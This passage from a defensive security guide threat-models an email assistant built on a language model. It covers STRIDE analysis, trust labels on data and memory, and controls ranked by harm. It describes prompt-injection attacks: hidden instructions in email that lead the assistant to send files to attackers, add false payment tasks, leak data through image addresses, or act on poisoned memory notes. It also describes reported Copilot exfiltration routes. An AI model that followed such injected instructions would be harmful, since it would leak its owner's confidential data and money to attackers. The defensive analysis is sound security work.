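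The move to CVSS 4.0 hasn't settled where one system ends and another begins, even in the examples in OWASP's guide. The guide tells analysts to count harm to every system an agent can reach. But in one example, false data makes a water-treatment agent shut off a city's supply, and the guide records no harm to subsequent systems. That score treats the water supply as part of the agent, yet the same example gives the agent a full point for working with downstream infrastructure.

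SANS, a security training organisation, describes AIVSS as a version of CVSS modified to deal with agents' non-determinism. But the formula doesn't include an attack success rate. The non-determinism rating measures how much an agent's behaviour varies, not how often attacks succeed. A team that switched its assistant from GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6 Astra would make each attempt far less likely to succeed, but its AIVSS score could stay the same. The team could claim the change as a stronger mitigation, but the guide doesn't say how low a success rate has to be for a defence to count as strong.

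## A worked threat model of an email assistant

Suppose a company gives every employee an assistant built on a language model. It can read its owner's inbox, search company files, keep a long-term memory and send email. Its owner might ask it to summarise the morning's messages, or to look up a budget figure and email it to a supplier. The system is small enough to answer all four of Shostack's questions about it, and it has the abilities that most of the attacks described so far depend on.

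### The diagram

Shostack considers ordinary data flow diagrams adequate for systems that contain language models, and this one needs only the usual shapes:

- Three outside parties: the owner, correspondents (anyone who exchanges email with the owner) and web servers on the internet.
- Two processes: the language model, and the application, which is ordinary code that assembles the prompt and carries out the tool calls the model proposes.
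- Four data stores: the mailbox, the company files, the memory and the log.

Twelve data flows connect these elements. Correspondents send email to the mailbox. The owner sends requests to the application and gets answers back. The application reads the mailbox, the files and the memory, and writes to the memory and the log. It sends prompts to the model, receives the output, and sends email to correspondents. The twelfth flow, which is easy to leave out, is the request sent to a web server when an image in an answer is displayed. In EchoLeak, the data left through such a request.

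STRIDE per element produces 67 threats for this diagram: six for the outside parties, 12 for the processes, 13 for the stores (including repudiation for the log) and 36 for the flows. Many of these threats, such as someone stealing the owner's password, have nothing to do with injection, and the team can handle them as it would in any email system.

Three trust boundaries matter most for injection. The first separates the company from the outside world, and incoming email, outgoing email and image requests all cross it. The second surrounds the model, and the prompt crosses it going in and the output crosses it coming out. The third surrounds the memory, and notes cross it when the application saves them and when the application reads them back.

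The boundary around the language model comes from two earlier exercises. In 2023, AI Village, a community of security researchers and data scientists, published a threat model that put a two-way boundary between the language model and outside content. Besides the familiar check on input, a two-way boundary requires checking the model's output, because an outsider's text may have shaped it. In the email assistant, the application should treat every tool call the model proposes as if an outsider had requested it.

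*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), the other exercise, from the security consultancy NCC Group, treats a model as an asset, a control and a threat actor at once. The assistant's model is an asset because attackers may want its system prompt or computing power. It is a control if the company relies on it to enforce a rule, such as never emailing salary data to outsiders. It is a threat actor because anyone whose text it reads may be able to direct it.

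The last two roles conflict, because a component that an attacker may control can't also be relied on to protect records. Brauchler therefore recommends protecting records with ordinary access controls and denying the model anything designers would deny an attacker. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the email assistant, which is designed to read both strangers' messages and private files.

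### How far to trust the model's output

A later article, NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, gives a rule that is easier to apply: a model deserves no more trust than whoever wrote the least trusted text in its prompt. This resembles the principle David C recommends, but it also covers prompts with several authors. If a prompt contains a developer's instructions, a user's request and public product reviews, the output deserves only as much trust as the reviewers do.

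In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft turned this idea into checks that software can enforce. Their system, FIDES, attaches two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When a model reads several pieces, its output is labelled untrusted if any piece was untrusted, and readable only by people who may read every piece. Before a tool call with real consequences, FIDES can check that the call came from trusted data and that every recipient may read what it sends.

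Here is how the labels would follow one email through the assistant:

1. A supplier's email arrives. The application labels it untrusted and readable by the owner and the supplier.
2. The owner asks for a summary of the inbox. The email enters the prompt, so everything the model writes from then on is untrusted, including any tool call it proposes.
3. The model saves a note about the supplier. The note keeps the email's labels.
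4. The next day, the owner asks for help with a budget, and the model reads the note. The new session becomes untrusted, although nobody has opened an email in it.
5. The model opens the budget, which the owner and two colleagues may read. Only the owner appears on both lists, so only the owner may read text drawn from both the note and the budget.
6. The model proposes emailing the budget to the supplier. The application refuses for two reasons: the proposal came from an untrusted session, and the supplier may not read the budget.

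The note in step 3 stays untrusted even if the model has completely reworded the email. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies the same principle to summaries, because otherwise an attacker could make an instruction trusted by getting a model to rephrase it.

Step 4 works only if the labels last as long as the notes. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. The MemLineage design stores a label with every note and cryptographically signs both, so an attacker who gets into the memory can't relabel a note as trusted without invalidating the signature.

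Step 1 is also difficult because a sender's address is a poor guide to trust. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a message that the security company Barracuda found in October 2026, with hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. The message appeared to come from the recipient's own mailbox, had a trusted spam score and came from a public-sector domain. It is safest to label all incoming email untrusted, along with any company file that outsiders can edit or that somebody saved from an email.

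### What the rule costs

The rule has to be this strict because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced the output. For now, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), designers can only assume that the output carries the labels of everything the model read. An email assistant would therefore be in an untrusted session almost all the time and could hardly ever send anything. *AgentKernel* (2026) warns that giving a whole session its strictest label also makes most of the memory unusable, and proposes labelling each memory entry according to the passages that support it.

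Another way to keep the assistant useful is to hide untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. In FIDES, the application can store emails in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. If the owner asks the assistant to send three emails to a colleague, the model can do this without reading them. If the owner wants a summary, a second model with no tools writes one, which goes into another variable. The recipient comes from the owner's request, so an injected instruction can't change it, though it can still distort the summary. Brauchler had proposed dividing the work in a similar way, using placeholders instead of variables.

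FIDES stopped every attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and prompt injections. SPA, which also protects memory, reduced the success rate of one standard attack to zero on the original benchmark and to 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. But its checks also reduced the usefulness score from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the linked version. Girrens and Wang explain that many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside data, which the checks forbid. Replying to an address given in an email is an everyday example.

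### Eight threats, ranked by harm

The table lists the main injection threats to the assistant before the company adds any controls. Harm is high if confidential data or money leaves the company, medium if the damage stays inside it, and low if the attack only causes delay or expense.

| Rank | Entry point | What the assistant does | STRIDE letter | Harm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incoming email | Finds company files and emails them to the attacker | I, E | High: confidential files leave | Refuse to send from an untrusted session, or require approval |
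| 2 | Incoming email | Adds a false urgent task to a summary, such as changing a supplier's bank details | T | High: the owner pays the attacker | Link each task to its source; confirm payment changes by phone |
| 3 | Incoming email | Asks a colleague, in the owner's name, to approve a payment | S | High: the colleague approves it | Require approval; mark messages that the assistant wrote |
| 4 | Incoming email | Puts private data in the address of an image in its answer | I | High: the data leaves when the image loads | Load nothing from outside addresses in answers |
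| 5 | Note in memory | Follows an instruction saved from an old email | T, then I | High: data can leak in any later session | Keep labels on notes; let notes expire; allow rollback |
| 6 | Any of the above | Acts through the owner's account, so the log names only the owner | R | Medium: investigators blame the wrong person | Log the source of everything in the prompt, where the assistant can't alter it |
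| 7 | Shared company file | Sends a restricted file to colleagues who may not read it | E, I | Medium: the file stays in the company | Check recipients against the file's list of readers |
| 8 | Incoming email | Searches the files over and over | D | Low: delay and a larger bill | Limit the steps in each task |

Published sources support several of these threats. Barracuda describes an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false task about payment details, though it doesn't say how common such emails are. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) also analyses an email assistant, and includes sending messages to colleagues among an attacker's likely goals. It includes deleting email too, which is missing here because this assistant has no tool for it.

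The controls for memory come from *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which recommends treating an agent's memory like a database, with version history, expiry and rollback. Detecting changes is not enough, because an unaltered note may have been harmful from the start.

The ranking assumes the injection has succeeded and is based only on how much harm could follow. This fits Brauchler's view that every asset the model can reach is exposed. It also avoids the dispute between the two DREAD analysts, because nobody has to decide how many attempts the attacker gets.

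Likelihood only breaks ties, and here it depends on how much else has to go right once the model obeys the attacker. Emailing files comes first because it needs only two tools that the assistant uses every day. A false task or a message to a colleague also has to deceive a person, and the false task ranks higher because Barracuda has seen it in real email. The image has to get past any filter on links. The saved instruction has to work twice, when the model writes the note and when it acts on it. The misleading log ranks above the restricted file because any of the other attacks can lead to it.

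### The case against ranking by harm

Five of the eight threats have the top rating. Almost any agent that reads outside messages and can act on private data would get a similar result, so a company with 20 such agents would rate all of them critical and learn little about where to start. The order of the top five also depends entirely on likelihood, which the method was supposed to give little weight.

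A second objection is that the ranking does not reflect how well a model resists injection. Switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which is much harder to inject, would leave every harm rating in the table unchanged.

Ignoring likelihood can also lead to bad spending decisions. Suppose a leak would cost $1 million but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year, while a false payment would cost $50,000 and has a 1 in 50 chance. Ranking the threats by harm alone puts the leak first, even though its expected loss is $100 and the false payment's is $1,000.

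This argument would be decisive if companies knew the probabilities, but they rarely do, and an attack that nobody has thought of yet doesn't appear in any test. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a good example. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reports three new ways to steal data through Copilot with a single email. They come from the team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft's injection filter failed to stop them, and the data left by three routes:

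- Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched an image whose address contained the data.
- Copilot created a document containing a malicious address, and Microsoft's background systems opened the address.
- Code that Copilot ran in a sandbox got round the limits on network access.

Microsoft patched all three between September and November 2026, and Cato knows of no affected customers. Cato sells AI security products, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Still, a team that rated data theft through Copilot as unlikely after the EchoLeak fix would have been wrong for more than a year.

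Ranking by harm is therefore most useful within a single system, where it shows which abilities need controls outside the model. It is much less useful for choosing between 20 agents with the same rating. A company making that choice needs attack success rates from tests of its own agents, even if the rates soon go out of date.

### Removing an ability or requiring approval

The table below shows how three changes to the design would affect the threats:

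| Threat | Original harm | The assistant can't send email | The owner approves every email | The assistant has no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails files to the attacker | High | Removed | Blocked if the owner notices | High |
| Adds a false task to a summary | High | High | High | High |
| Emails a colleague in the owner's name | High | Removed | Blocked if the owner notices | High |
| Leaks data through an image | High | High | High | High |
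| Follows an instruction saved in memory | High | High | High | Removed |
| Leaves a log that names only the owner | Medium | Medium | Possibly worse | Medium |
| Sends a restricted file to colleagues | Medium | Removed | Blocked if the owner notices | Medium |
| Searches the files over and over | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Taking away the ability to send email removes three threats, two of them rated high. This alone doesn't satisfy the Rule of Two, because data could still leave through an image. If the company also blocks outside images, the false task becomes the most serious remaining threat, and a saved instruction can do little except distort later answers. Removing the file search would have limited benefit, because the inbox also contains a lot of private data.

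Approval keeps the assistant more useful, but it depends on the owner's attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it suits an email assistant fairly well, since people who ask for an email expect to look at it before it goes. Checking an email is easy on a computer but much harder through a voice interface. Requiring approval only for messages that leave the company would still prevent leaks to outsiders, but not a false request to a colleague.

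Even a careful owner can miss some attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe hiding stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen, so the owner approves a reply that looks normal. The application should strip such characters before it displays the email for approval. NCC Group adds that the confirmation must not depend on the agent, so the owner should confirm with a button in the application rather than a "yes" that the model interprets.

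Approval could make the log more misleading, because the log would also record the owner's agreement, making an employee who was tricked look guiltier. The log should therefore include exactly what the approval screen displayed.

### Testing the assistant and reopening the threat model

Answering the fourth question, whether the team did a good job, requires several kinds of test. In the simplest, the team replaces the language model with a script that proposes actions an attacker would want, such as emailing the budget to a stranger, and checks that the application refuses them. The result should be the same every time, so the team can run this test whenever the code changes.

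Tests with the real model should cover every row of the threat table and repeat each attack many times. Some tests should span several sessions. Girrens and Wang had to extend AgentDojo to do this because the original resets the agent between tasks, so it can't detect an attack stored in memory for a later session.

They also describe an attack that needs no injected instruction. A user asks an agent to save the details of an invoice on Monday and to pay it on Tuesday, but the invoice contains an attacker's account number. The agent does what the user asked and pays the attacker, so a test that only checks whether the agent disobeys the user would miss the attack. The email assistant can't make payments, but it could save a false address for a supplier and later send a confidential reply there.

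The team should also measure how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes, because employees may find ways around a control that blocks half their work. Brauchler recommends giving outside specialists who test the system the design documents, the system prompt and access to someone who knows the system. Models respond slowly and unpredictably, so testers who have to work this out for themselves waste much of the time the company is paying for.

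How often to repeat the tests with the real model is a matter of judgement. Once a year is clearly too seldom, given how quickly new models replace old ones. Repeating them for every new model version, and at least every three months, would be more sensible. Three kinds of change should also reopen the threat model itself:

| Change | What the team should redo |
|---|---|
| A new tool | Add its data flows to the diagram, consider what an attacker could do with it, and rate the harm again |
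| A new data source | Find out who can write to it, label it, and trace every path from it to the outside world |
| A new model version | Repeat the injection tests and reconsider the order of tied threats; the harm ratings stay the same unless the new version comes with new abilities |

A supplier can make any of these changes without the customer asking, so somebody at the company has to read the release notes. Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose software that would regenerate the threat model whenever someone adds a component, and people would review the new version at their next session. They have reported only an early trial with ChatGPT-3.5 on a simple application, so for now a team would have to notice changes on its own.

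A company should also revisit its threat model when an attack on a similar product is published. After ReLeak, for example, a company whose assistant can create documents should check whether any of its systems automatically open the addresses in those documents. If one does, the diagram needs a thirteenth data flow.
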